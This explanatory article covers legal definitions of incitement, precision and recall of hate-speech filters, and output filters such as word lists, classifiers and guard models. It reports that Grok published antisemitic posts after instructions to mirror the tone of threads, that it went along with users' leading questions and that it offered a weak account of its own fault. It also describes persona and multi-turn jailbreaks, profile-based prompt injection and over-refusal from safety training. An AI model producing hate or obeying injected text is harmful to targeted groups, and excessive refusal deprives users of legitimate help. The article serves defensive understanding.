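# Filtering hate speech in AI chatbot outputs: output filters, user reports and the limits of deletion

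## What is incitement to hatred, and where can a chatbot be stopped from producing it?

Incitement to hatred is speech that urges people to hate, discriminate against or attack a group because of a trait such as religion or ethnicity. It is a crime in many countries. Chatbots can now produce it too. A chatbot answers users' messages with text from a large language model, a system that has learned which words tend to follow which from enormous amounts of writing, some of it hateful. Most chatbots answer one person in a private window, but some post on social networks, where a hateful reply can reach a crowd within minutes. For example, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic text on the social network X in July 2025.

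Developers can intervene at several points, from choosing the training text to checking the output before publication. At each point they need a definition of what to stop, but lawyers, platforms and researchers do not agree on one.

### Insult, hate speech and incitement

Incitement to hatred is hate speech that urges others to hatred, discrimination or violence against a group. Hate speech in general is text that attacks or demeans people because of a protected trait such as religion, ethnicity, disability or sexual orientation. If the Orrinites were a religious minority, "Orrinites are dishonest by nature" would be hate speech, and "Nobody should rent to Orrinites, and the ones on our street need to go" would also be incitement. Telling an Orrinite "You are a fool, and so is your brother" would be an insult but not hate speech, because it has nothing to do with their faith.

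*xList-Hate* (2026) breaks hate speech detection into yes-or-no questions. It starts from two conditions that recur across laws and platform policies. The text must have a protected target, and it must convey hostility or contempt towards that target. Abusive text without a protected target is not hate speech. Severity then rises from dehumanisation and scapegoating to calls for exclusion, threats and incitement to violence, which can be implicit or explicit.

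Official definitions set different thresholds for what counts as hate speech. *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025) compares several of them. The Council of Europe's 1997 recommendation includes expression that merely justifies hatred based on intolerance. The United Nations' 2019 strategy sets a low bar by including "pejorative language" about people on the basis of their identity, and acknowledges that international law has no agreed definition.

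Even people who apply the same written rule disagree about particular texts. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, had three trained native speakers label each of 540,000 tweets under Twitter's own hate policy. In one of their checks, all three annotators had agreed on only 103 of the 423 tweets that at least one of them had called hateful. Researchers score filters against human labels of this kind, so this disagreement affects everything that follows about accuracy.

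### What the law prohibits

The main international rule is Article 20(2) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty of 1966. It covers advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred when it amounts to "incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence". In *General comment No. 11* (1983), the UN Human Rights Committee told states that the article requires them to pass laws against such advocacy, and complained that some had not. The article does not list disability or sexual orientation as grounds, but it does cover calls to discriminate that do not mention violence.

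Courts still have to decide when advocacy becomes incitement. The UN human rights office, OHCHR, held expert workshops on this question that ended in Rabat, Morocco, in October 2012. The resulting Rabat Plan of Action, which appears in OHCHR's *Report of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2013), sets a high threshold for restricting speech, on the principle that limits must remain the exception. It cites definitions from the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19, under which hatred is an intense and irrational enmity towards a group, advocacy requires an intention to promote that hatred publicly, and incitement means statements that create an imminent risk of discrimination, hostility or violence. The plan proposes six factors for criminal cases. The last column below adds what a filter could detect about each from the text alone.

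| Factor | What a court examines | What the text alone reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The social and political situation in which the words spread | Almost nothing |
| Speaker | The speaker's standing with the audience | Almost nothing |
| Intent | Whether the speaker meant to incite; negligence and recklessness do not suffice | Hints in the wording |
| Content and form | How direct and provocative the words are, their style and arguments | Most of it |
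| Extent | Reach, frequency, medium, size of the audience | Nothing |
| Likelihood of harm | Whether the words had a reasonable probability of moving people to act against the group | Little |

Suppose a chatbot writes that the Orrinites on our street need to go. It might write this to one user in a quiet town, or post it to a million followers the morning after a riot outside an Orrinite temple. A text-only filter would give both messages the same score, although a court would treat the two cases very differently. The High Commissioner writes in the OHCHR report that judging incitement depends on local conditions, history and political tensions, and that an independent judiciary is therefore vital.

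The company that runs a chatbot can supply part of the missing context. It knows whether a reply will be public, how many accounts follow the bot and often which country the user is in, and it can make its filter stricter accordingly. Intent is harder to establish. Part of the Rabat test is whether the speaker means to promote hatred, which is hard to apply to a language model. Whether the intent of the user or the company can count instead is a question of liability.

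In practice, a filter applies a content rule, usually the broader rule against hate speech, rather than the legal test for incitement, so it blocks much that no court would punish. This is compatible with the Rabat plan, which distinguishes criminal expression, expression that may justify only a civil suit or administrative sanction, and lawful expression that still raises concern about tolerance and civility. A company may decline to publish any of these.

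American law draws the line much later. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). A Ku Klux Klan leader had invited a television reporter to a rally where hooded figures, some armed, burned a cross. In a filmed speech he said that if the government went on suppressing white people, there "might have to be some revengeance taken". An Ohio court fined him $1,000 and sentenced him to one to ten years in prison. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction, holding that a state may forbid advocacy of force or lawbreaking only if it aims at "imminent lawless action" and is likely to produce it. According to a commentary printed with the opinion, the conviction was reversed because the speaker's conditional phrasing fell short of an immediate call to violence, and the ruling is still the controlling precedent.

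Article 20 counts hostility as a harm in itself, but the American test does not consider it. The sentence about not renting to Orrinites would almost certainly be protected speech in the United States, because it is not about to cause anything unlawful. The test limits governments, though, and does not stop an American company from filtering its own chatbot as strictly as it likes.

### When the same words are acceptable

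Hateful words also appear in texts that oppose hatred. Philosophers of language distinguish using a phrase from mentioning it, for example by quoting someone else. "Orrinites are dishonest by nature" uses the phrase. A history lesson might mention it by explaining that "the slogan that Orrinites are dishonest by nature came from a rival guild of traders who wanted the Orrinites' market stalls." Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, point out that journalism, teaching, court documents and personal testimony all depend on mention, as does counter-speech, in which people answer hateful or false claims online.

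Their study shows why filters get this wrong. In 1,826 pairs of a harmful statement and a reply to it, the longest sequence of words shared by both averaged 3.4 words. A filter that flags the shared phrase will therefore flag the reply too. GPT-4, a leading model at the time, mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies to hate speech. When asked only whether a text was hateful, it wrongly flagged about 9% of these replies. Perspective, a widely used commercial scoring service, wrongly flagged about 21% with its score for attacks on identity. Prompts that explained the distinction reduced the errors. Those models are old now, but the problem persists. Tonneau and colleagues found the same confusion in the best conventional classifiers they tried on real tweets. People who answer hatred are often its targets, so these errors partly harm the people under attack.

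Fiction is also difficult to filter. Readers understand that a novelist who gives a villain a bigoted speech is not recommending it, but a chatbot's user can ask for the same speech about a real minority, cut it out of the story and post it alone. Some users ask for a character specifically to get around a chatbot's restrictions. *Guardians and Offenders* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 372 studies, reports that assigning a persona to a model can increase its harmful output up to sixfold. A filter that allows anything labelled as fiction is easy to fool, but ignoring the label would block many legitimate stories. Access to the whole conversation helps because the user's request often shows what the text is for.

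### From training data to published reply

Suppose a user tags a public chatbot under a news story about a polluted well and asks who did it. The chatbot's reply originates in training months earlier, when the developer first trains a language model on web text that, in this example, includes old forum threads blaming Orrinites for fouled wells. The earliest point at which the developer can intervene is before training, by removing such threads. Jonker and Gomstyn, in IBM's guide *Purifying AI*, describe filters that score raw text for hate and abuse so that developers can discard the worst of it.

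A further round of training, known as safety tuning or alignment, rewards the model for acceptable answers, and a hate filter can supply the reward. According to Zhang and colleagues, tuning reliably removes overt slurs but leaves subtler bias, because it changes the model's output without changing the underlying associations. The model still associates Orrinites with wells, and some questions may bring that association out.

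After training, the operator writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that the chatbot receives before every conversation. It might include a rule against blaming whole groups for single events. Operators like system prompts because they can change one in a minute without retraining the model. Being so easy to change also makes mistakes likely, and an instruction to be blunt or provocative can push replies towards the text that the tuning was meant to suppress.

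Next, an input check can examine the user's question before the model answers and refuse a request for a hateful speech. Here the question about a well looks ordinary, so the check lets it through. Input checks are generally weak against harmless-looking questions. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment that could induce 82% of toxic chatbot replies through conversations of several turns that seemed benign.

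The model now writes: "Orrinites, as usual. Someone should clear them out of the valley." An output filter can stop this text before it reaches the public. An output filter is any check, separate from the chatbot, that examines generated text and can block or change it. Some are lists of words, and others are guard models, which are language models that check text against a written policy. The operator can replace a blocked reply with a short notice or have the chatbot try again. All the earlier measures make a bad reply less likely. Because the output filter examines the reply itself, it can catch a failure whatever its cause, as long as it identifies the reply as hateful.

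If the filter misses a hateful output, the chatbot posts it, and the operator can only delete it after people have been able to see it.

A private chat goes through the same stages up to the output filter, but the reply then reaches only one person, who has often asked for the text. Deleting it achieves little because that person has already read it. The law may also treat private replies differently. The European Union's Framework Decision of 2008 punishes "publicly inciting to violence or hatred", and *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech* (2020), which turns that decision into yes-or-no questions for labelling text, treats the public element as always present in a public social media post. A private reply does not obviously meet this requirement. But a chatbot with a bad association can give the same hateful answer to thousands of people separately, and any of them can copy it onto a public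 page.

### Counting a filter's mistakes

Many filters give each text a score rather than a yes or no. As Jonker and Gomstyn explain, the score, perhaps from 0 to 1, shows how likely the text is to contain hateful or abusive language. The operator chooses a threshold, and the filter treats any text that scores above it as hateful. Wherever the threshold lies, the filter will still block some harmless texts (false positives), such as the history lesson about the slogan, and let some hateful ones through (false negatives).

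The counts below are invented. They are for one filter run at two thresholds on 10,000 replies, 30 of which are hateful. That proportion is close to what Tonneau and colleagues found on Twitter, where 0.29% of tweets were hateful and 0.025% were violent hate. Chatbots may produce more or less, depending on the model and what users ask.

| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful, blocked | 24 | 12 |
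| Hateful, let through (false negatives) | 6 | 18 |
| Harmless, blocked (false positives) | 96 | 8 |
| Harmless, let through | 9,874 | 9,962 |

Precision is the share of flagged texts that are hateful. At the lower threshold the filter flags 120 replies and 24 of them are hateful, so precision is 24/120, or 20%. Recall is the share of hateful texts that the filter flags, here 24/30, or 80%. At the higher threshold precision rises to 12/20, or 60%, and recall falls to 12/30, or 40%. F1 combines the two into one number, their harmonic mean:

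F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This gives 0.32 at the lower threshold and 0.48 at the higher one.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is nearly useless here because a filter that never blocked anything would be right 99.7% of the time. The rarity of hate speech also explains the poor precision at the lower threshold. The filter wrongly blocks less than 1% of harmless replies, but there are so many harmless replies that these errors outnumber correct blocks four to one.

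Real filters face the same trade-off. Tonneau and colleagues tested widely used classifiers on their tweets in eight languages and found no threshold that gave both high precision and high recall. When they asked GPT-5.1 for a single verdict on each tweet, it reached high recall but very low precision. The classifiers did rank tweets usefully, and the 3.2% with the highest scores included about half of the hateful ones. But an operator who blocked that 3.2% would, on the average figures, remove roughly twenty harmless tweets for every hateful one and still miss the other half of the hateful tweets.

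F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, but an operator may have good reason to weight them differently, so F1 alone can't determine where to put the threshold. The higher threshold has the better F1 in the table, but it lets through 18 of the 30 hateful replies. That might be tolerable for a writing assistant in a private window, where false positives interrupt people's legitimate work. The operator of a bot that posts to millions of people would probably rather lose 96 harmless replies than let the hateful ones through.

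## What went wrong with Grok in July 2025?

On 8 July 2025 Grok posted praise of Adolf Hitler and attacks on Jews to X for most of a day. xAI blamed old instructions that a code update had added to the bot's prompt. Elon Musk, who owned both xAI and X, blamed manipulation by users, and outside researchers pointed to the training data and the bot's published instructions. These accounts are mostly compatible, but none explains why nothing stopped the posts before publication. xAI announced a filter to block such posts before they appeared but did not describe it.

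### From the announcement to the shutdown

Anyone on X can tag Grok's account in a post, often with a question such as "is this real?", and the bot replies publicly. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, traces the events to June, when Musk complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media". On 21 June he asked X users for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true", which he planned to use as training material. Many of the replies were false, including one that denied that people are exposed to second-hand smoke.

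On Friday 4 July Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly". Over the holiday weekend the company changed the bot's public system prompt, instructing Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". According to the technology news site The Decoder, the rest of that sentence limited the instruction to well-substantiated claims. Fortune (2025) dates the change to Monday 7 July and reports that Grok's answers tilted to the right afterwards.

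At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, xAI made another change, which nobody outside the company could see. It updated code that runs before the bot answers, and the update added retired instructions to the prompt.

The best-known posts of 8 July began after a troll using the name Cindy Steinberg called children killed by floods at a Christian summer camp in Texas "future fascists". Grok treated the account as genuine. It linked the surname to Jews and left-wing activism, and added a catchphrase that antisemites use when they see a Jewish name. When a user asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, Grok named Hitler. Asked why, it described the methods of the Holocaust with approval. It also called itself "MechaHitler". Other posts from those days insulted politicians and prompted responses from a Turkish court and the Polish government.

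The posts varied in how openly they expressed hatred. Approval of mass murder is close to incitement by almost any definition, and should be easy for an output filter to detect. The catchphrase contains no slur and names no group, so a list of forbidden words would probably miss it.

According to CBS News, Grok wrote several times that it had been wrong about Steinberg and then went back to making antisemitic comments about her, sometimes in the same conversation. At about 6 pm Eastern time it wrote that "an earlier model iteration" was to blame, but xAI later said that the fault had nothing to do with the underlying model. A chatbot has no record of what its operator has changed unless someone gives it one, so its account of its own failure is weak evidence.

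xAI's staff noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July and switched the bot off at about 3:13 pm Pacific time, at least three hours later. By then the update had been live for a little over 16 hours. That evening Grok answered only with images, or not at all. Musk gave his explanation on 9 July, the day he launched Grok 4, a newer model whose release he had already planned. xAI's apology and its technical account followed in the night of 11 to 12 July, and Grok's text replies resumed.

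### xAI's explanation: retired instructions

For every reply, an operator's software combines the system prompt with the posts in the thread and the user's request, and sends everything to the model. xAI said the fault was in this kind of code. Its technical statement, which the web page *groks instructies* reproduces, includes the full text that the update added.

Some of the added instructions were harmless, such as the rule to answer in the language of the post. Others described Grok as "maximally based", internet slang for voicing unpopular opinions without apology. xAI ran ablations, experiments that remove parts of a system to see whether the fault disappears, and identified three instructions that contributed to the fault. The first was to speak bluntly and not be "afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second was to understand the tone, context and language of a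 post and reflect them in the reply. The third was to reply "just like a human" and keep the exchange engaging.

Suppose that three people in a thread have blamed the Orrinites for a polluted well, and a fourth tags the bot. If the bot has been instructed to match the tone of the thread, it is likely to reply with another accusation. The instruction to be blunt makes it less likely to refuse. xAI described much the same process, in which the three lines led Grok to reinforce whatever leanings users had already shown, "including any hate speech in the same X thread".

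The timing supports this explanation, because the worst posts fall within the 16 hours. xAI also reported that no other service built on its Grok models was affected, as expected if the fault lay in the code around the X bot. But the company did not publish the experiments, so outsiders cannot check whether it found the right lines.

Imitation of users also doesn't explain some of the posts well. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that Grok sometimes produced Nazi references without any prompting. Imitation explains those only if somebody had written something similar earlier in the thread. None of the added instructions mentions Jews or Hitler. They made Grok more likely to repeat hatred, but the model must have learned the antisemitic catchphrase and its meaning in training or from posts it was reading.

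xAI's list of causes does not include the published instruction about politically incorrect claims, but The Decoder, citing The Verge, reports that the company removed it on the night of 8 July. xAI may have done so as a precaution before its experiments were complete, or the old and new instructions may have been worse together than apart. Fortune mentions that a prompt update two months earlier included a warning not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media, and the retired text contains almost the same sentence. If the retired text dates from that spring, Grok had already run on at least part of it without an outburst on this scale. xAI did not say whether its experiments tested the combination.

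### Musk's explanation: too eager to please

Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated". This fits the exchange about historical figures, in which the user asked a leading question and the bot gave the suggested answer.

Musk's two-sentence explanation is also compatible with xAI's technical account, since an instruction to match users' tone is an instruction to go along with them. The two accounts assign blame differently, because Musk's leaves out that the bot was following text written at his own company. xAI's later wording also presents the abuse as something users did to Grok. The company said it had disabled Grok because of "increased abusive usage", and in the apology, as quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), it thanked users for helping "to identify the abuse of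 @grok functionality". Users did provoke the bot, but any bot that answers strangers in public will be provoked, and its operator has to plan for that.

### The researchers' explanations: training data and a sensitive prompt

Alex Mahadevan, who works on AI at the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, told Czopek that Grok had learned partly from X posts, which can be full of misinformation and conspiracy theories. He added that "a single sentence can fundamentally change the way these systems respond". Jeremy Blackburn, a computing professor at Binghamton University, said that developers align every model to some set of preferences, so a chatbot reflects the people who made it.

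Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics, gave a similar explanation in Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). He thought the prompt changes had encouraged a model trained on unfiltered material to reproduce the toxic parts of that material. He called this a chronic problem and cited Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Users goaded it into making racist and antisemitic statements in less than 24 hours, and Microsoft took it down.

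Unlike xAI's explanation, these account for where the hateful content came from and why a few lines of text could release so much of it. But the researchers had no access to Grok's internal workings. Mahadevan, Blackburn and Hall also spoke before xAI revealed the retired instructions, so they could have known only about the published prompt change. They were right that instructions had caused the change in behaviour, but according to xAI they were looking at the wrong ones.

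eWeek's later article *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* adds to the confusion about the causes by reporting that a rogue employee was blamed for the July posts. xAI had given that explanation for an earlier episode, in May. The article also repeats what the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati told The New York Times about steering such a model: "It's not that easy to control."

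Together, the explanations suggest that Grok learned antisemitic associations in training and was told in its retired instructions to follow the mood of a thread, which some users made hostile. The published instruction may also have contributed. xAI did not mention an output filter in its account of the causes, but if Grok had one before 8 July, it failed to catch some very explicit text.

### What xAI said it did

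xAI announced its remedies in two stages, on 8 July and in the technical statement four days later.

| Remedy | What xAI said | What it did not say |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | It was "actively working to remove the inappropriate posts" | How many posts there were |
| Output filter | It had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X" | How the ban worked or how often it erred |
| Code | It had removed the retired instructions and "refactored the entire system" | Whether the faulty update had gone through the usual tests |
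| Testing | It had simulated the posts and threads that set off the bad replies | The results, and whether later versions would face the same test |
| Monitoring | It had added "observability systems and pre-release processes" | What these would look for |
| Published prompt | It would put the bot's new system prompt on GitHub, a site for sharing code | Whether other code could still add text to it |

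Deletion was incomplete at first, and The Decoder found some of the posts still accessible after the shutdown. The simulations are the most convincing item in the table because they tested the repaired bot on the inputs that had caused the failure, but they would show little about how it handles other kinds of hostile threads.

xAI gave the least detail about the filter, the measure that matters most for the future. The Decoder noted that the company did not specify the new measures, and Czopek asked xAI what it was doing about hate speech but got no reply. The promise is a single sentence in a post from Grok's account. CBS News treats that post as a statement by xAI, while Czopek attributes it to Grok, so its authorship is slightly unclear. The sentence does not show whether the ban was a word list, a guard model or just a new line in the system prompt, which would not be an output filter.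 xAI gave no threshold and no figures for precision or recall, and it did not say which languages the ban covered or whether it applied to images as well as text.

The public also could not see the ban at work that evening. The post announcing it appeared at about 7 pm Eastern time, some 45 minutes after xAI had switched the bot off, so there were no text replies to filter. The technical statement's list of corrective actions does not mention the ban. The filter may have been part of the new "observability systems", or xAI may have thought that removing the instructions had settled the matter.

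xAI was similarly vague about its users' part in finding the fault. The post of 8 July credited "the millions of users on X" with helping the company to "quickly identify and update the model where training could be improved". Four days later xAI said that the cause was independent of the model, in which case better training would not have been the repair. The technical statement calls feedback from X users "a significant help to monitoring", alongside the work of technical staff.

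Feedback here could mean formal reports, angry replies, or screenshots that spread across the network. xAI did not say which of these its staff read, how many complaints arrived, or whether any came in before employees noticed the problem themselves. It also did not say whether anyone used the complaints to build or adjust the filter. Its thanks to users are therefore good evidence that complaints helped reveal the failure, but not that they improved any filter.

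### Earlier failures and earlier fixes

Before the July posts, there had already been a sign that a small change to Grok's instructions could do great damage. In February 2025, users asked the bot to show its reasoning and found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an engineer at xAI, blamed an employee who had made the change without approval and said that the company reversed it "as soon as it was pointed out by the users".

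In May, Grok began to mention "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory about the killing of white farmers, in replies to questions about baseball, animals and taxes. According to The Decoder (2025), xAI attributed this to an unauthorised change to the system prompt in the early hours of 14 May, and restored the earlier version. Around the same time, Grok expressed doubt about the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust. xAI did not make clear whether the same change had caused those replies.

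After the May episode, xAI promised to publish its system prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review. These were sensible responses to a rogue edit, but they did not prevent the July failure. xAI says the July instructions came in through a code update, and it has not explained whether the review rule applied to that update. Outsiders could read the official prompt on GitHub, but not the retired instructions that the code was adding to it.

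### What happened after the fix

xAI went on changing the prompt. The Decoder, summarising an analysis by The New York Times, reports that on 11 July Grok received new instructions to be more independent and not to "blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media". On 15 July, a week after the Hitler posts, xAI brought back an earlier prompt that again allowed politically incorrect answers.

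By contrast, according to another mid-July report, BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses*, the company appeared to have removed the permission to be politically incorrect from Grok 4's prompt. The two reports may concern different prompts, since the X bot had its own specialised prompt. The Grok 4 update followed a separate fault in which, among other problems, the "MechaHitler" label returned through web search, according to the software developer Willison.

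If xAI did restore the instruction to the X bot, it presumably believed that the instruction had not caused the outburst, or that other safeguards now made it safe. The first belief would match the company's experiments, in which it traced the outburst to three other lines. The second would depend on a filter about which the public knows almost nothing. The absence of another outburst after 15 July could not show whether either belief was correct, because xAI had changed the code, the prompt and perhaps the filter within a few days.

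On 8 March 2026, Sky News reported that X's safety teams were urgently investigating "hate-filled, racist posts" that Grok had written in response to users' prompts, according to Reuters' *X investigating "racist and offensive" posts generated by Grok AI chatbot* (2026). Reuters could not immediately verify the Sky video, and neither X nor xAI immediately commented. If the report is accurate, some hateful text was still getting past whatever ban xAI had introduced eight months earlier. The ban may still have been useful, but nobody outside the company knows how many such texts it blocked.

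In August 2026 users got Grok to publish abuse by putting offensive text in their X profiles and asking the bot to repeat it. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) reports that Grok falsely accused Musk of a crime and called for his killing. Prompt injection means placing text where a model will read it and treat it as an instruction. The term came from Grok itself, so it deserves the same caution as the bot's excuse in July 2025, although an earlier IBTimes UK report also describes users getting the bot to repeat text from their profiles.

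The weakness resembles the one that xAI said it had repaired. In July 2025 Grok echoed the posts in a thread, and in August 2026 it echoed profiles. xAI had deleted three bad instructions, but strangers could still get their own words into the bot's public replies. Even if the promised hate speech ban had worked as intended, it could have let the August posts through, because they attacked one man and not a group with a protected trait. To stop them, xAI would have needed a check that also covered threats and false accusations against individuals.

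## How do output filters work?

An output filter classifies a chatbot's reply, and the operator's software acts on the result. Filters range from lists of forbidden words to language models that reason about a written policy. A word list takes almost no computing power to run but misses any hatred that avoids the listed words, while a language model can use a noticeable share of an operator's computing power. xAI has not said which kind it used for Grok. Hateful replies are so rare that most alarms from any filter are likely to be false, and the operator has to decide how many false alarms to accept.

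### Why refusal training is not enough

Developers first try to make the chatbot itself refuse to produce hate speech. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people provide good answers to many prompts, the developer uses these to train a model that scores answers, and further training pushes the chatbot towards answers with high scores. Veale (2024), in *From Guard Rails to Epic Fails*, calls this "inner regulation" and a final filter "outer regulation". He points out that the training only changes probabilities. Offensive text becomes much less likely, but the model can still produce it, and a cleverly written prompt can make it likely again.

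Training a chatbot to give safer answers can make it refuse too many requests, and correcting for this can leave some unsafe answers. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes an experiment that rewarded a small chatbot whenever a guard model rated its answer safe. On a test made up mostly of harmful requests, the share of safe answers rose from 47.5% to 99.7%, but the chatbot refused 96.6% of requests. When the team also rewarded helpfulness and penalised refusals, the refusal rate fell to 5.3%. The share of safe answers was then 86.5% according to one judge model and 98.1% according to another, still much higher than for the original chatbot.

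OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, adds filters to models that it has already trained to answer safely, an approach that its *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) calls "defense in depth". This helps because the two layers tend to fail for different reasons. A prompt that gets a chatbot to play a bigoted character does not alter the filter, which only has to classify the chatbot's output. xAI's retired instructions would not have altered a separate filter either. The layers are less independent if the developer builds both from the same underlying model, because both may then fail to recognize the same kinds of hate speech.

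### Word lists

A word-list filter compares the reply with a stored list and blocks it if anything matches. This takes a tiny fraction of a second, and the operator can add a new word at once. Veale describes WordFilter, a list the programmer Darius Kazemi wrote for Twitter bots. It matches entries anywhere in the text, even inside longer words, so it catches insulting compounds but also blocks "homology" and the English town name "Scunthorpe". Matching only whole words would let "Scunthorpe" through, but would also let through the compounds and any spelling the list's author had not thought of.

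Longer lists of banned words block more harmless text. In 2016 Coca-Cola invited people to add their own words to an animated picture and screened them against a large list. According to Veale, the writer Ian Bogost ran an English dictionary through the app and found that it rejected "capitalism", "igloo" and "taco".

Hatred expressed in ordinary words is a more serious problem. In the reply about the polluted well, "Orrinites, as usual. Someone should clear them out of the valley," the only word a list could sensibly contain is the group's name, and listing that name would stop the chatbot from discussing Orrinites at all. Similarly, listing "Hitler" would have blocked some of Grok's worst posts, but also any history answer that names him.

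Word lists are still useful as a backstop. Veale argues that every text generator that learns from its users should have a word list, because even a simple one would have caught the slurs that users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016.

### Trained classifiers

A classifier gives a text a score. To build one, developers collect thousands of texts, have people label each as hateful or harmless, and train a model until its scores agree with the labels. The simplest classifiers count words and short sequences of words, and give more weight to unusual ones. Larger classifiers start from a language model, which converts the text into numbers that also reflect word order and context. These larger classifiers can learn that "clear them out of the valley" is threatening when "them" means a group of people and harmless when it means fallen trees.

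OpenAI's free moderation tool returns scores from 0 to 1 in 13 categories, two of which concern hate speech. The "hate" category covers text that expresses or encourages hatred of people because of a protected trait, such as caste, nationality, religion or disability. The "hate/threatening" category covers hateful content that also includes violence or serious harm towards the targeted group.

Neither category corresponds to incitement to hatred. "Nobody should rent to Orrinites" urges discrimination without violence, so by these definitions it belongs only under "hate", along with remarks that only insult the group. Hatred of a group without a protected trait, such as chess players, counts as harassment. The harassment categories also cover threats against individuals, such as Grok's call in August 2026 for Musk to be killed.

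OpenAI built its current moderation classifier on GPT-4o, an earlier chatbot model, and calibrated the scores to reflect likelihood, according to its *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*. A score of 0.8 should therefore mean an 80% chance that the text is hateful, but only if the mix of texts resembles the one used for calibration. If hatred is much rarer among a chatbot's replies, fewer than 80% of the replies that score 0.8 will be hateful. OpenAI also says it plans to keep upgrading the model, so developers may need to recalibrate any rules that rely on the scores.

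Classifiers often go wrong by learning a shortcut. A conventional classifier learns from labelled examples rather than from the policy itself. If most of the training texts that mention Orrinites attack them, the name alone will raise the score, and the filter may block a reply that gives the opening hours of an Orrinite temple.

OpenAI acknowledges a bias of this kind in its own classifiers. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a partial remedy that used training examples built from templates such as "[subject] is selfish". The sentence served as a hateful example when the subject was a real group and as a harmless one when it was an object such as a black blanket. The classifier therefore had to learn from the subject and the description together, because neither alone showed whether the sentence was hateful. OpenAI added 69,000 such examples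 to the training data for an earlier version. That version's average score for hateful content rose from 0.417 to 0.551 on a measure that summarises precision across all levels of recall, where 1 is perfect.

Classifiers take little computing power to run but are slow to change, since a new policy requires new labels and more training. They can also be very small. Jonker and Gomstyn report that IBM's classifier with 38 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) runs eight times faster on an ordinary processor than its predecessor, which has 125 million.

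OpenAI's tool is current in late 2026, and the examples in its guide use the chatbot model GPT-6.2 Astra. Google's Perspective will remain active only until 31 December 2026, according to *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* by Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs it. Jigsaw accepted requests for access only until February and is not offering to help users move to another tool. Operators who still depend on Perspective will need a replacement and new thresholds, because another classifier's scores will not mean the same thing.

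### Guard models

A guard model is a language model that judges text against a written policy. Meta's Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters and can run on a single graphics processor (GPU). Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes how it checks a reply:

1. The operator's software writes a prompt containing a list of unsafe categories, the user's message and the chatbot's reply.
2. The prompt asks for an assessment of the last message only.
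3. The guard model writes "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line.
4. If the verdict is "unsafe", it lists the codes of the violated categories on the second line.

The guard model should output "unsafe" for the reply about the well, followed by "S10", the code for hate. Meta's definition of S10 covers content that is hateful towards people because of a protected characteristic or that perpetuates negative stereotypes. Operators can change these descriptions. Including the user's message helps the guard model tell a reply that uses hate speech from one that only quotes it, for example when a pupil has asked which slogan the rival traders spread about Orrinites.

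The operator can also get a score from a guard model. A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* explains that developers can use the probability of the first token as the probability that the text is unsafe, and then apply a threshold. Some software doesn't provide this score. The interface described on the *Llama Guard* page of Mozilla.ai's documentation returns only the verdict and the codes, so developers who use it can't adjust a threshold.

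The Qwen Team's guard model, Qwen3Guard, has a third label, "controversial", for texts on which reasonable policies differ. To create training examples, the team trained a stricter and a more permissive model and gave this label to texts that the two models classified differently. An operator can treat controversial texts as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

Guard models often err because their developer and the operator define harm differently. The Qwen Team found that the guard model WildGuard closely matched the labels in one test collection but was much too strict by the labels in another. Language is another limitation. Meta optimised Llama Guard 4 for English and leaves developers to test it in other languages.

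In late 2026, operators can still download Llama Guard 4 from Meta and run it themselves. NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview* offers it for commercial use. The hosting company Groq stopped running it on 29 March 2026, according to LLM Gateway's *Llama Guard 4 12B*.

### Models that reason about a policy

Some guard models can apply any policy that the operator writes. OpenAI released one, gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025 and still offers it for download on its *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* page. The operator supplies a policy and a text, and the model writes out its reasoning and then a conclusion. If a new insult for Orrinites starts to spread, the operator can add a sentence about it to the policy the same day, without retraining the model. Staff can also read the reasoning to find out why the model flagged a reply.

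This flexibility takes time and computing power. OpenAI uses a similar internal tool, and in some recent launches it spent up to 16% of its total computing on this kind of safety reasoning. OpenAI has also observed that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard.

Written policies leave many cases undecided. A rule against demeaning people for their religion may not mention quotations, jokes that a group tells about itself, or reports of what a politician said. Badhe and Tiwari (2026), in *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*, argue that models fill these gaps by associating keywords with hatred, and so wrongly flag many posts that mention minorities.

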